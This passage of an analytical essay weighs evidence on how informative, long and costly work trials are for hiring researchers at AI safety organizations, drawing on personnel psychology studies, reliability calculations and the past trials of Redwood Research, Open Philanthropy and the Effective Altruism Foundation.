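An organization that runs a trial has already interviewed the finalist, so it needs to know how much the trial improves a prediction based on both. That depends on how far the two agree. With validities r₁ and r₂ and a correlation of r₁₂ between the two scores, the validity of the best weighted combination is

R = √[(r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)].

Suppose the interview has a validity of 0.42 and the trial 0.44. If their scores correlate at 0.3, their combined validity is 0.53. If they correlate at 0.7, it is only 0.47, because the trial mostly repeats what the interview showed. The trial is equally valid in both cases, but it adds more than twice as much to the interview's validity in the first.

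The dispute between Hobbhahn and the supporters of trials is most usefully read as a question of whether the trial picks up differences that the interview misses. A trial can do this without being better than the interview overall, and even if the interview partly captures the four traits. No safety organization has published the correlation between its interview and trial scores, although any that keeps both could calculate it in an afternoon.

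### From ordinary jobs to research

Schmidt and Hunter wrote that their conclusions apply mainly to the middle 62% of American jobs by complexity, such as skilled manual work and mid-level office jobs. Research is well outside that range. In the data they used, mental ability tests predicted performance better as jobs became more complex, with correlations rising from 0.23 in unskilled work to 0.58 in professional and managerial work. This pattern might suggest that a short reasoning test should work especially well for researchers.

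Evidence from PhD students points the other way. *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues, 2017) found that scores on the GRE, the standard American admissions test, did not help predict which students at Vanderbilt University would finish the degree or publish more first-author papers. These students had all been admitted, so their scores varied less than those of all applicants, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the general figures carry over.

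A University of North Carolina study comes closer to comparing interviews with joint work. *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O'Connell and Cook, 2017) followed 280 biomedical PhD students who started between 2008 and 2010 and counted their first-author papers up to July 2016. Applicants typically had five half-hour interviews with different faculty members before admission. Among the 142 students with usable interview scores, those with the best scores published no more than the others.

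Referees did better. Each applicant had three, usually researchers who had supervised them, and each referee chose a rating from "exceptional" down to "below average". Students with the highest average ratings went on to average 1.92 first-author papers, against about 1.14 for students in the two lowest groups. The opinion of someone who had watched a student do research was helpful, but the number of months the student had already spent in research made no difference.

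The result supports using trials, with some reservations. Hall and colleagues point out that the data exclude students whom the university rejected. However, the university made offers to roughly three-quarters or more of the people it interviewed, so the interviews had not removed many. A student's paper count also depends on their supervisor and on luck. The larger problem is that a referee had often known the student for much longer than two weeks. The study is therefore better evidence for asking a former supervisor than for running a short trial, and it doesn't show how many weeks of joint work an employer needs.

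### Whether supervisors read a trial correctly

Even people who know an employee well often disagree about how well that employee performs. Sackett and colleagues cite an average reliability of 0.61 for measures of overall performance in non-managerial jobs and 0.46 in managerial ones. In research, as in management, good work takes many forms and results come late, so the lower figure may be the better guide. A supervisor who has watched one project for two weeks is unlikely to rate a candidate more reliably than that.

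Ratings are more reliable when averaged over more judges. In a note on ratings by colleagues, Schmidt and Hunter put the reliability of an average over ten raters at about 0.91, which implies about 0.50 for a single rater. For four raters, the same formula gives 4 × 0.50 / (1 + 3 × 0.50), or 0.80. Four people are judging Ines separately, so one person's dislike of her style shouldn't decide the outcome. All four could still be wrong if the project suited her unusually well, or if her conduct during the trial didn't last after she was hired.

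AI agents have made it harder for supervisors to judge a researcher's work. Elicit's engineers now spend most of the day steering teams of agents. In early 2023, a supervisor could learn a lot about a researcher from code they wrote in six hours. Today an agent may have written similar code in minutes, so good code is weak evidence about the person who asked for it.

A researcher's contribution has shifted towards deciding what to run and whether to believe the result. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that AI brings the largest productivity gains on complex work, which is also where it most needs human oversight. Claude can assemble an overview of a research topic in minutes, but the overview's value depends on the user's ability to judge it.

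If Ines made her mistake under these conditions, an agent would have written the script that cuts off the programs, run it, and produced a tidy graph with a confident explanation. Her supervisor would need to know whether she looked at the raw inputs, what made her suspicious, and whether she asked the agent to check its own work or checked it herself. A presentation on the last Friday shows none of this, so a supervisor who sees only the presentation may be assessing the agent's work rather than hers.

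The supervisor could ask Ines to keep a short log of her decisions, or go over some of her instructions to the agents with her at each check-in. Agents may even make a trial more informative, because someone who can run five experiments in a day has to decide five times what to run next. A two-week trial would then include many more of the choices the supervisor wants to see, but someone would have to be watching when Ines makes them.

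### What the finalist learns

A trial also gives the finalist information about the organization, which would be useful even if the supervisor's verdict were worthless. Interviews provide some of this information. Hobbhahn found that organizations' public writing ran three to six months behind their current work, and he learned about their latest plans from interviewers. He also learned about himself by doing projects. More than once he was convinced he should work in some area of AI safety, started a project in it, and quickly found he didn't enjoy it or wasn't good enough at it.

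In two weeks, Ines can find out whether her supervisor answers questions, how the team treats a failed experiment and how late people stay. An interviewer might describe all of this honestly and still get it wrong. If she dislikes what she sees, she can turn the job down, which is much less disruptive for both sides than leaving after six months. But a finalist who gave up a job to attend the trial may have nowhere else to go, and so may have no real choice.

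The organization could give her this information by making the offer first and inviting her to spend two weeks with the team before she answers. She would learn nearly as much about the job without having to impress anyone.

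## How being on trial changes behaviour

Ines can't work at her usual pace, as a finalist who already had an offer could, because four people have ten days to judge her. They will use those days to guess how she would work in an ordinary month next year. She will probably try harder than usual, which would make her look better than she is, but she may also be nervous, which would make her look worse.

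Neither effect would matter if it were the same size for everybody, since the best finalist would still rank first. But if one finalist always works hard and another does so only when watched, they look the same during the trial, and the employer discovers the difference months after choosing between them.

### Typical and maximum performance

Psychologists distinguish between typical performance, which is how someone works day to day, and maximum performance, which is how the same person works when they know they are being judged for a short time. The distinction in its modern form comes from Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988), who studied supermarket cashiers. They measured typical performance by the average number of items a cashier scanned per shift and the number of entries the cashier cancelled. They measured maximum performance by speed and accuracy in several timed sessions of a few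 minutes. The two measures were only weakly correlated, so a cashier's speed in a timed session was a poor guide to their speed on a normal shift.

Their explanation is that nearly everyone tries hard in a maximum-performance situation, because people know they are being evaluated, accept that they should do their best, and have a task short enough to hold their attention. The remaining differences between people are mostly in ability. On an ordinary day, performance also depends on what people choose to work on, how hard they work and whether they keep going.

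Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested this in a laboratory with 138 people, who spent an hour and a half looking up prices on the websites of two hardware retailers. The task was deliberately tedious, and eight other volunteers gave up before the end. Under maximum-performance conditions, people put in more effort, and effort explained less of the differences in their performance while knowledge and skill explained more.

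The meta-analysis *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance* (2012) found a correlation of 0.42 between typical and maximum performance. If a trial measured maximum performance perfectly and nothing else, its validity for typical performance would be about 0.42, the same as the average for structured interviews in the 2022 revision. The comparison is rough, and because the correlation varied with task complexity, the figure for research could be quite different.

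### Where a two-week trial falls

Typical and maximum performance are the ends of a continuum, and a work trial has features of both.

| | Cashier's timed session | Ines's trial | Ordinary month in the job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows about the evaluation | Yes | Yes, throughout | Only now and then |
| Feels she must do her best | Yes | Yes | Less so |
| Short enough to stay focused | Yes | Partly | No |

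Most studies of maximum performance have observed people for minutes or hours, and a few for a couple of days. In *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, Klehe and Latham (2008) observed people for five days, which makes theirs the closest study to a work trial. They followed 167 MBA students at a Canadian university through their first term. To measure maximum performance, they used a five-day team project that counted for a quarter of a course grade. The instructor told the students that their teammates were rating their teamwork throughout and that the ratings would affect the grade. To measure typical performance, they had members of each student's regular study group rate the same behaviours over the four months. The students did not know about these ratings in advance.

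The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.34. Students also did slightly better in the project week, by 0.17 points on a 0-to-4 scale.

Some of the mismatch comes from disagreement between raters, because different classmates gave the two sets of ratings. If the average of four classmates' ratings has a reliability of 0.80, as in the earlier calculation for Ines's four judges, then correcting for that disagreement raises the correlation from 0.34 to 0.34 / 0.80, or about 0.43. But the students reported only a little more pressure during the project than during the rest of the term. A finalist probably notices a bigger change between a trial and a secure job, so the correlation for trials could be lower.

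Klehe and Latham had also interviewed 79 of the students near the start of term, asking each the same questions about working in teams. Answers about what a student would do in a difficult situation correlated at 0.41 with the four-month ratings, but at only 0.25 with the ratings from the project week. For answers about past behaviour, the correlations were 0.34 and 0.11. The interviews therefore predicted ordinary teamwork about as well as five days of observed teamwork did. The sample is small and the questions were specific to that MBA programme, but the result is some evidence against the view that only joint work shows how a person behaves from day to day.

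A two-week trial probably shows something closer to a candidate's maximum performance than to their typical performance. This matters little for some of what Ines's supervisor wants to know. Trying hard doesn't give anyone good judgement about which experiment to run first, so a good choice on Tuesday is fair evidence of ability. The difference matters more for habits that depend on effort. Ines opened the raw inputs the morning after a colleague questioned her graph, but her supervisor can't tell whether she would do it unprompted in her seventh month, on a project she is tired of.

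Novelty adds to the problem. Klehe and Anderson note that people who start a job often go through a "honeymoon" before they notice its disadvantages, and that their motivation may then drop. Ines could easily spend her whole trial in this honeymoon.

### Absence at an Italian bank

A longer trial should show more typical behaviour, since few people can push themselves indefinitely. But people can apparently keep up some good behaviour for months. In *The effect of employment protection on worker effort*, Ichino and Riphahn (2005) followed 545 men and 313 women whom a large Italian bank hired for white-collar jobs between January 1993 and February 1995. These employees had no protection against dismissal for their first twelve weeks. Ichino and Riphahn counted their days of absence each week for a year.

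Absence jumped once the protection began, especially among men. In an earlier version of the study, Ichino and Riphahn (2001) reported that days missed per week more than doubled.

The sudden rise in absence suggests that new employees had been taking fewer days off because the bank could still dismiss them. Absence would have risen smoothly if they had slowly learned that their colleagues often took days off, or had gradually stopped worrying about their careers. Twelve weeks is longer than most trials at safety organizations, so lengthening a trial may not reveal someone's usual behaviour while the hiring decision is still open.

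The study is weaker evidence about researchers, because someone can be at their desk every day and still choose bad experiments. Absences can also double without mattering much if they were rare to begin with. Going from one missed day in 50 to one in 25 would hardly affect a year of research. Finalists in Berkeley may also relax less suddenly after a trial, because most American employers can dismiss staff at any time.

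More importantly, the bank result concerns the average employee. An organization choosing between finalists needs to know whether the people who did best in the first twelve weeks also did best later, and average absence could have risen whether or not they did.

### When stress hides ability

One bad day matters less in a two-week trial than in a one-hour interview. But stress about the trial does not average out in the same way, since it can last for the whole trial.

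Stress could also suppress the behaviour a safety organization most wants to see. A nervous finalist may choose an experiment that is likely to work over a more informative one, avoid a question that might sound stupid, or correct a mistake without telling anyone. Ines told the team her script had been cutting programs off, which was easier for her than it would be for someone who had given up a job to be there. Triallists at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, have also reported stress.

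Seeing how a finalist copes with stress is useful if the stress comes from a deadline or a failed experiment, because they will face those again in the job. But the stress of not knowing whether they will have a job next month mostly ends with the offer, so a supervisor who marks them down for it may underrate how well they would work once hired.

### Redwood Research's long trials

In March 2023, anonymous critics posted a long assessment of Redwood Research on the EA Forum after showing Redwood a draft. Redwood started in 2021 and grew quickly. At its peak it had 15 researchers, including people on work trials, and by the time of the critique it had 10.

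The critics wrote that trials at similar organizations usually lasted weeks. At Redwood, they had heard of trials lasting several months, the longest of them four months, and of several triallists who found the pressure and uncertainty stressful. They argued that people on trial always feel under evaluation. Even so, they granted that trials "remain one of the more reliable methods of gauging mutual fit", so the strain might be justified. They advised Redwood to:

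- set a standard length and keep trials as short as was practical;
- make its expectations clear and review triallists formally;
- give people more support during trials;
- consider offering them jobs sooner.

This testimony is useful but hard to weigh. The critics relied on conversations with current and former staff and people who had spent time around the office, and they left out some details to protect confidences. They did not say how many trials ran for months or what share of triallists struggled. They also described layoffs and a high rate of burnout among employees, so some of the triallists' stress may have come from working at Redwood rather than from being on trial.

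Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, replied in the comments. He thought Redwood's most important error had been trying to grow too quickly, which had strained its relatively inexperienced managers. He felt bad that this had contributed to some people having an unexpectedly bad experience there, and expected Redwood to manage a smaller staff better. He also disagreed with the critics on some points, but did not mention trials.

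Another commenter learned from an automated email that their short-term contract with Redwood had ended early. They asked several staff whether they had been dismissed and got no response. They called this very uncharacteristic and were still optimistic about Redwood, but thought it could communicate better about hiring, trials and dismissals. After talking to Buck Shlegeris, then the chief technology officer, they added that the episode seemed to have been a communication problem. The contract may not have been a trial, but a triallist who heard nothing for days would have been just as unsure of their status.

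A four-month trial gives a candidate's effort time to settle towards its usual level. It also prolongs the uncertainty about being hired, so even in the third month a supervisor may not be seeing how the candidate would work with a secure job.

People can now also work with Redwood's staff through its MATS stream, which has a fixed end date and so removes one of the uncertainties the critics described. The existence of this stream doesn't show whether Redwood still runs trials, or how long they last.

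### How supervisors misjudge a trial

Even if a finalist behaved exactly as she would in the job, her supervisor could still misjudge her, and liking her is one of the easiest ways to do so. According to *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, supervisors' ratings of people's work can depend on height, facial attractiveness, unconscious ethnic bias and the halo effect, in which one good impression improves the judgement of everything else. A supervisor who has lunch with a finalist for two weeks has much more opportunity to become fond of her than an interviewer with fixed questions and an hour to ask them.

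The problem may be large. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* cites Scullen and colleagues (2000), who found that only 21% to 25% of the variation in performance ratings came from the person being rated. At 25%, a single supervisor's rating would have a correlation of √0.25, or 0.5, with that person's actual performance.

A supervisor's liking for a candidate can also bias an organization's checks on its own trials. If the supervisor who favoured Ines in the trial rates her work a year later, the two ratings may agree because the supervisor still likes her. The trial would then seem valid even if it had measured little besides charm. A fairer check would use ratings from someone who had no part in hiring her.

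The difficulty of the project is another source of error. Take some invented numbers, for the chance of getting a clear result in two weeks:

| | Easy project | Hard project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong researcher | 90% | 30% |
| Weaker researcher | 60% | 10% |

The strong researcher does better on either project. But if she gets the hard one and the weaker researcher gets the easy one, he is twice as likely to finish with something to show. Supervisors may not notice the difference in difficulty, because nobody knows exactly how hard a research question is before trying it. Redwood spent a long time on a project to train a language model never to describe injuries, and its staff later wrote that they "fell well short" of their target. A triallist on a project like that could have done good work and still had little to present.

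Luck can also make people look better than they are. Sackett gave the example of someone who makes seven of ten free throws in basketball when concentrating. If he once makes ten in a row, his maximum performance is still seven, because he can't make ten on demand. A single successful experiment in a two-week trial could likewise be luck.

Supervisors may also be reluctant to reject someone they know, even when doing so doesn't mean dismissing an employee. By the second Friday, Ines has helped a colleague find a bug and knows the names of everyone's children. Most of the team wanted to hire her before she arrived. If her work is only adequate, her supervisor will be tempted to call it promising or to extend the trial for another month. An extension would spare everybody an unpleasant conversation but leave Ines waiting for a decision.

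### Written criteria and a second reader

The research lead can make some of these errors less likely by writing down the criteria before Ines arrives. For her project, the criteria might be whether she finds a cheap first test within three days, whether she reports her own mistakes, and whether she stops when several attempts give the same result. The lead should also write down what a strong trial would look like if the experiment finds nothing. Otherwise the team will have to decide this on the last Friday, when they already know whether they like her and whether the project worked.

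Criteria can be too rigid. If Ines discovers on Wednesday that the question makes no sense, dropping it may be the best decision she makes in the fortnight, even if she then misses half the items on the list. The team can make an exception in such cases and record why, so that somebody can later check whether the exceptions mostly went to people it liked.

A second reader helps correct for the supervisor's liking for Ines and reluctance to reject her. This reader is a researcher who has not met Ines and who reads her code, decision log and final write-up with her name removed. The reader writes a verdict before hearing the supervisor's. If 25% of the variance in one judge's ratings reflects real differences between candidates, and the two judges' errors are unrelated, the average of their ratings has a reliability of 2 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.40. Its correlation with candidates' real standing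 is then √0.40, or about 0.63, compared with 0.5 for the supervisor alone.

In practice the gain would be smaller, because both judges are looking at the same project and would share any error caused by its difficulty. The reader could reduce this error by estimating how hard the question was before seeing the results. The reader also can't see how Ines took criticism, so a disagreement with the supervisor doesn't always mean the supervisor was biased, but it does give the team a reason to ask what the supervisor saw that isn't in the written work.

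Neither remedy corrects for the extra effort people make on trial. To learn how Ines usually works, the employer would do better to ask someone who worked with her for a year and had no reason to tell her they were paying attention.

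## How long a trial must be to be informative

Each extra week of a trial keeps a finalist away from a job for another week, so it matters how much the employer learns in that time. No safety organization has published evidence on this. The best-documented case is a three-month trial that Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, ran for twelve people in 2018. It was hiring generalist research analysts to help evaluate its grants and the reasoning behind them, which is quite different from Ines's experiments on AI models.

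### Three months at Open Philanthropy

*Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (Muehlhauser, 2019) describes a hiring round that Open Philanthropy opened in February 2018. Applicants went through a résumé screen, three remote work tests and an interview. Open Philanthropy then invited 17 people to an in-person trial starting in September, and twelve took part. Muehlhauser doesn't explain why the other five did not. Participants received a salary, health insurance, help with housing, and severance if they got no offer. Open Philanthropy hired four of the twelve, plus one applicant whose work tests were so good that it didn't ask for a trial.

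Nearly all the triallists worked on the same large project, estimating the likely impact of Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare programme. Each also did at least one project closer to what they might specialize in. The trial also included seminars, a forecasting workshop, guest speakers and a few outings, so the assessors had somewhat less than three months of work to judge.

In most cases, the assessors didn't feel they could judge a candidate well until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser saw many things to improve, but doubted that Open Philanthropy could reach that point in much less than four to six weeks, at least at that time.

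One reason was that Open Philanthropy was still finding out what the work should look like. It wanted analysts to review how its past grants had performed and to investigate key premises behind its choice of causes, and it had not done much of this before. It had no finished examples to show the triallists and too few training materials, and the triallists were unclear about how the staff would evaluate them. In that position, a supervisor can't easily tell whether poor work is due to a weak triallist or a confusing assignment.

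Some of the early work tests came from GiveWell, which had refined them over years. They seemed fair and reliably informative, but they didn't closely resemble the job. A new test that simulated evaluating a grant was closer, but it may have given too much credit to people who already knew certain ideas. The team faced the same trade-off when it designed tasks for the trial. Some of those tasks were frustrating to work on, and the assessors learned little from them.

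An organization with better-defined work should need a shorter trial. Ines's supervisor has a clear question, published experiments to show her as models, and an agreed idea of what a successful result looks like. A safety team that hires someone to start a new line of research is closer to Open Philanthropy's position and should need a longer one.

The assessors also may have felt confident at two months without having become accurate at that point. They knew they had three months, so they had little reason to reach a verdict in week four. Testing whether the later weeks improved their decisions would require comparing their impressions at four weeks with their final verdicts and with how the hires turned out. Open Philanthropy has published no such comparison. Muehlhauser suspected that several of the applicants it did not take on could excel there in future, which suggests some false negatives.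 But part of the problem was that Open Philanthropy lacked the materials to train them, which a longer trial would not have fixed.

The triallists reported that the programme was more stressful than Open Philanthropy had realized. Muehlhauser did not expect to run another on that scale soon. He expected to try out far fewer people each year, with a programme tailored to each. Karnofsky described the same plan in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, and said the trial programme was one part of the hiring round that had been harder than hoped. Their main difficulty was running twelve trials at once, with a lot of standardized work, and neither concluded that three months was too long.

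A shorter trial isn't necessarily easier on candidates. Giving What We Can judged its eleven-hour trial too intense and stressful, and unrepresentative of working there.

### One week at the Effective Altruism Foundation

The Effective Altruism Foundation ran a trial in 2018, partly because it knew that Open Philanthropy used them, but its trial was much shorter. It had two jobs to fill, one in research and one in operations, and four finalists. Three finalists spent a week in its Berlin offices and the fourth took part remotely. Research candidates did two projects with the person who would supervise them, and operations candidates did five. The foundation also arranged for finalists to meet each staff member individually, and it contacted their references that week.

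After another week of discussion, the foundation made two offers and invited a third finalist to an extended trial. By then it believed it understood the candidates' strengths and weaknesses very well. One week therefore seemed enough for most of the finalists, but not all.

This is hard to compare with Open Philanthropy's two months, though it looks far quicker. The foundation was filling two specific jobs, at least one of which consisted of fairly familiar tasks, and it had references as well as the trial. It had also set itself a tight timetable, so it had to reach some conclusion after a week, whereas Open Philanthropy could wait. The foundation acknowledged that it could not tell how well any of its measures predicted job performance.

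It had some of the same trouble with unclear tasks, particularly in the remote trial, and thought closer supervision would have caught some of the problems earlier. Unclear tasks do more damage in a short trial. If Ines misunderstands her project on Monday and nobody notices until Wednesday, she loses two of the five working days in a one-week trial, but only two of sixty in a twelve-week one.

Afterwards the foundation considered a longer trial that would better represent ordinary working conditions. One idea was to let each candidate choose between one week and four. About five years later, a commenter objected that people who could manage only one week would have far less time to prove themselves than those who did four.

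### Why an extra week helps

Longer trials are more reliable because luck tends to average out. Suppose Ines's supervisor scores her work each week. The score depends partly on her ability and partly on luck, such as a server that fails on Thursday or a first guess that happens to be right. Over several weeks the good and bad luck partly cancel, while her ability affects every score.

If one week's score has reliability r, the average over k weeks has reliability

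r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which also lay behind the earlier figure of 0.80 for Ines's four judges.

The formula comes from defining reliability as the share of variance in scores that is due to real differences between finalists. If those differences contribute 3 units of variance to a week's scores and luck contributes 7, reliability is 3 / (3 + 7), or 0.30. Averaging the scores over four weeks reduces the variance due to luck to 7/4, or 1.75, and raises reliability to 3 / (3 + 1.75), or 0.63.

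Nobody has measured the reliability of a week's trial, so 0.30 is only an illustration. The last column of the table uses the same numbers to show the chance that the better of two finalists scores higher, if their real abilities differ by one standard deviation and luck follows a bell curve. One standard deviation is a large gap within a group that has already passed every other stage.

| Length of trial | Reliability | Chance that the better finalist scores higher |
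| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | 0.30 | 68% |
| 2 weeks | 0.46 | 74% |
| 4 weeks | 0.63 | 82% |
| 12 weeks | 0.84 | 95% |

The early weeks help most. The second week adds 0.16 to reliability, while the last eight weeks together add 0.21. The reliability of a single week also matters a lot. If it were 0.15, twelve weeks would reach only 0.68.

The calculation also supports the objection to letting candidates choose between one week and four. Suppose two finalists both score 10 points above the average finalist, one after a week and the other after four. A careful assessor would attribute part of each lead to luck, and estimate that the first is about 3 points better than average and the second about 6.3. A candidate who chose one week because they had a job to go back to would get about half the credit for equally good work. A poor week should also count against them less, but that is little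 help to someone who needs to stand out.

These figures hold only under three conditions, none of which real trials meet: each week's work measures the same thing equally well, one week's luck is unrelated to the next week's, and the finalist's ability doesn't change.

### Time spent learning the job

The first week is usually less informative than the fourth, because the candidate still needs access to the computers, has to find their way around the team's code, and doesn't yet know whom to ask about what. Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues studied software developers in eight large product groups at Microsoft for *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*. New developers often took weeks or months to become as productive as existing staff, though the exact times are confidential. Having a mentor helped. In a survey of developers who had been at the company for 6 to 13 months, 267 of the roughly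 400 who answered a question about documentation thought that a lack of it had delayed their first contribution to the code.

Those records end in early 2014. An AI agent can now explain unfamiliar code to a newcomer, so engineers probably learn faster than they did then. It helps less with what the team tried last year and never wrote down.

Suppose the first week reveals nothing because the candidate is still learning the job, and the supervisor ignores it. The reliability of a two-week trial then falls from 0.46 to 0.30, the same as an ordinary one-week trial. The reliability of a four-week trial falls from 0.63 to 0.56, and that of a twelve-week trial hardly changes. If learning the job takes two weeks, a two-week trial is worthless and a four-week trial is as reliable as an ordinary two-week trial. Muehlhauser's doubts about trials much shorter than four to six weeks make sense for a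 job that takes that long to understand.

This undervalues the first week, because a supervisor can learn something from how a person learns new work. The greater danger is that the supervisor will count that week in favor of whoever already knew the tools, which would repeat the flaw in Open Philanthropy's grant test. An organization can reduce the problem by sending the documents and setting up accounts before the trial starts, which is much cheaper than adding a week.

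### Many weeks on one project

Luck also carries over from week to week if the finalist stays on one project. Ines might have spent a year on something similar, and would then look good in week one, week four and week twelve. A longer trial would make her supervisor more certain of how well she does this project, but wouldn't show how well she would do the next one.

Evidence from the American military suggests that this effect can be large. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) analysed hands-on tests of 26 Navy machinist's mates, who each did 11 tasks in a ship's engine room, and 150 Marine riflemen, who each did 35 tasks such as giving CPR or measuring distances on a map. Some people did well on one task and badly on another, while others did the reverse. These differences in which tasks people did well on accounted for 60% of the variation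 in the Navy scores and 55% in the Marine scores. With one examiner and one task, reliability was 0.19 for the Navy and 0.12 for the Marines. Reaching roughly 0.80 would take about 17 tasks in the Navy and 35 in the Marines.

A research project lasts far longer than a military task and includes many different activities, so one project should be a more reliable measure than one task. There is also a dispute about what the figures mean. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* reports a criticism by Cronbach and others that assessors typically give each task only once, so what looks like a mismatch between person and task may just be a good or bad day. This matters for trials because more weeks on the same project will average out bad days but not a poor match. Shavelson and colleagues separated the two with data from 26 schoolchildren who did two science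 tasks on two occasions. The match between child and task accounted for 32% of the variation, and a further 59% depended on the particular combination of child, task and occasion. Both kinds of luck seem to be real, though the sample is very small.

In the example, 3 of the 7 units of luck could come from how well the project suits the finalist, while the other 4 vary from week to week. Making the trial longer would shrink only those 4 if the finalist stays on a single project.

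| Length of trial | Spearman-Brown formula | First week reveals nothing | One project throughout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 weeks | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 4 weeks | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 12 weeks | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.47 |

In this example, the reliability of a single-project trial can never exceed 0.50, however long it lasts. Two unrelated projects of a week each would give 0.46, almost as much as twelve weeks on one project. By this standard, the Effective Altruism Foundation designed its week-long trial well, since everyone did at least two projects. But each new project needs its own learning time, and a week is too short for many research questions to run into informative problems.

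Open Philanthropy gave everyone a shared project, so nobody looked worse because they happened to get the hardest question. But the same project can still suit some people better than others, so the additional projects were important too.

The supervisor also usually stays the same throughout a trial. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples and found that two supervisors' ratings of the same worker correlate at 0.65 on average, and at 0.57 when the worker is a manager. More weeks with one supervisor won't remove that supervisor's personal tastes from the ratings. The military examiners agreed far more closely, but they marked each step of a task right or wrong, and research has no such checklist. Changing supervisors halfway through would probably help more than adding a week.

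### How slowly employers learn

Labour economists have tried to measure how long employers take to find out how good their workers are. Lange (2007), in *The Speed of Employer Learning*, estimated that employers' initial errors about a worker's productivity fall by half within three years.

Nobody can observe those errors directly, so economists infer them from wages. Ablay and Lange (2022), in *Approaches to Learn about Employer Learning*, explain the method and repeat it with more data. The method uses a survey of Americans born between 1957 and 1964 who had taken an armed forces ability test. Employers did not have the scores. Early in people's careers, wages depended on schooling and hardly on the score. As people gained experience, their wages followed the score more closely and their schooling less, which suggests that employers were gradually learning about the ability the test measured.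 In the newer estimates, errors fall by about 25% after one year, 50% after three and 75% after nine.

The economists' model has the same form as the Spearman-Brown formula, with years in place of weeks, and Lange's preferred value for one year is 0.26. For twelve weeks, or 12/52 of a year, the formula gives about 0.075. Taken literally, this means a twelve-week trial would remove less than a tenth of an employer's initial error.

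That is far too pessimistic for a trial. Wages in this model reflect what competing employers all know, and a supervisor who reads Ines's code every day knows much more than that. The estimates also vary widely. Errors took about eight years to halve for Americans born in the early 1980s, and between one and seven years for Norwegian men, depending on the method. A study of white-collar graduates at two large Japanese manufacturers used the firms' performance evaluations and promotions, so it comes closer to showing how one employer judges its own staff. It still found that errors took three to six years to halve.

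Ablay and Lange describe American evidence that employers already know much about graduates' skills by the end of college, which suggests that they have less left to discover. The same may be true of a finalist with a doctorate and several papers.

These estimates give a safety organization reason not to treat any trial as conclusive, though they don't show whether to choose two weeks or four. A further reason is that people change. Kahn and Lange (2010), in *Employer Learning, Productivity and the Earnings Distribution*, used 20 years of pay and performance records from one large firm and found that each worker's productivity kept shifting in its own way, so the firm had to keep learning about "a moving target". *The impact of job complexity and performance measurement on the temporal consistency* (2005), a meta-analysis, found that performance measures correlate less the further apart in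 time they are, though never falling to zero. Over a year, the stability of performance ranged from 0.67 to 0.85, depending on the job and the measure. Even a perfect measurement of Ines's performance in her trial would therefore be an imperfect guide to her next year.

### What one, four and twelve weeks can settle

In one week, a supervisor should be able to tell whether someone can do the basic technical work, whether they explain themselves clearly, and whether they clash badly with the team. A week is too short to rank two good finalists reliably, and usually too short to see how someone handles a real dead end. An organization that uses a one-week trial should treat it as a check on a decision it has nearly made, and give a lot of weight to the evidence it already has.

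Four weeks give a finalist time to learn the job, get a result, find out that it is wrong and try something else. That is probably enough to separate people who differ clearly if the work is well defined, but it is only the lower end of Muehlhauser's range for undefined work. Spending all four weeks on one narrow project would largely waste them. In the example above, two two-week projects give a reliability of 0.55, compared with 0.43 for one four-week project.

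Three projects of four weeks each would give 0.69 in the same example. Twelve weeks can show whether someone keeps a project moving after the novelty wears off and whether they can shape a vague question without much help. But as the Italian bank's new staff showed, even twelve weeks may not reveal how someone works when the job is secure. If maximum performance correlates at only 0.42 with typical performance, extending the trial from one week to twelve would raise its validity from about 0.23 to about 0.38, even if the Spearman-Brown calculation's other assumptions held.

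Few finalists need the longest trial. The Effective Altruism Foundation gave an extended trial only to the one person it was still unsure about, and Open Philanthropy hired its strongest test-taker without a trial. An organization that bases a trial's length on how unsure it still is about the candidate will learn more per week than one that gives every finalist a three-month trial. Organizations should decide in advance what result would justify an extension.

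## What a trial costs the organization and when it pays

A four-week trial of one finalist costs a safety organization roughly $15,000 in pay and staff time, and more if the project needs a lot of computing. Whether the trial is worth the money depends mainly on how long the organization would otherwise keep a poor hire and how many good finalists turn the trial down.

| Cost | Rough size for four weeks |
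| --- | --- |
| Finalist's pay | $11,900 |
| Supervisor's time | 12 hours |
| Project preparation and other colleagues' time | 22 hours |
| Computing | $4,000 to $8,000 |
| Travel and lodging | Depends on the distance |
| Access to confidential work | Risk of a leak, or a less realistic project |
| Delay | At least four more weeks before an offer |
| Finalists lost to faster employers | Unknown |

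### Pay and computing

The pay figure is based on four weeks at $155,000 a year, the midpoint of the range in FAR.AI's *Research Scientist* posting. Some employers would pay far more. In March 2026, METR advertised base salaries of $285,548 to $503,116 for technical staff. At those rates, four weeks would cost about $22,000 to $38,700, and a two-day trial like the one METR now uses would cost about $2,200 to $3,900, plus travel and lodging.

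Severance can cost as much as the trial. According to Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy offered three months' severance to anyone who finished the 2018 trial without a job offer. If all eight triallists it didn't hire accepted, it paid for 36 months of trial work and 24 months of severance to make four hires, or 15 months of pay per hire.

A trial's computing costs are easy to forget because they don't appear in the hiring budget. *The serious people are in War Mode*, an account by a former MATS fellow, puts the programme's computing budget at $1,000 per fellow per week, rising to $2,000 for the next cohort. A few fellows who trained models by reinforcement learning spent over $40,000 in three months. Ines's experiments, which only run existing models, would cost much less. If an organization wanted her results anyway, it would have paid for the computing even without a trial.

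### Staff time

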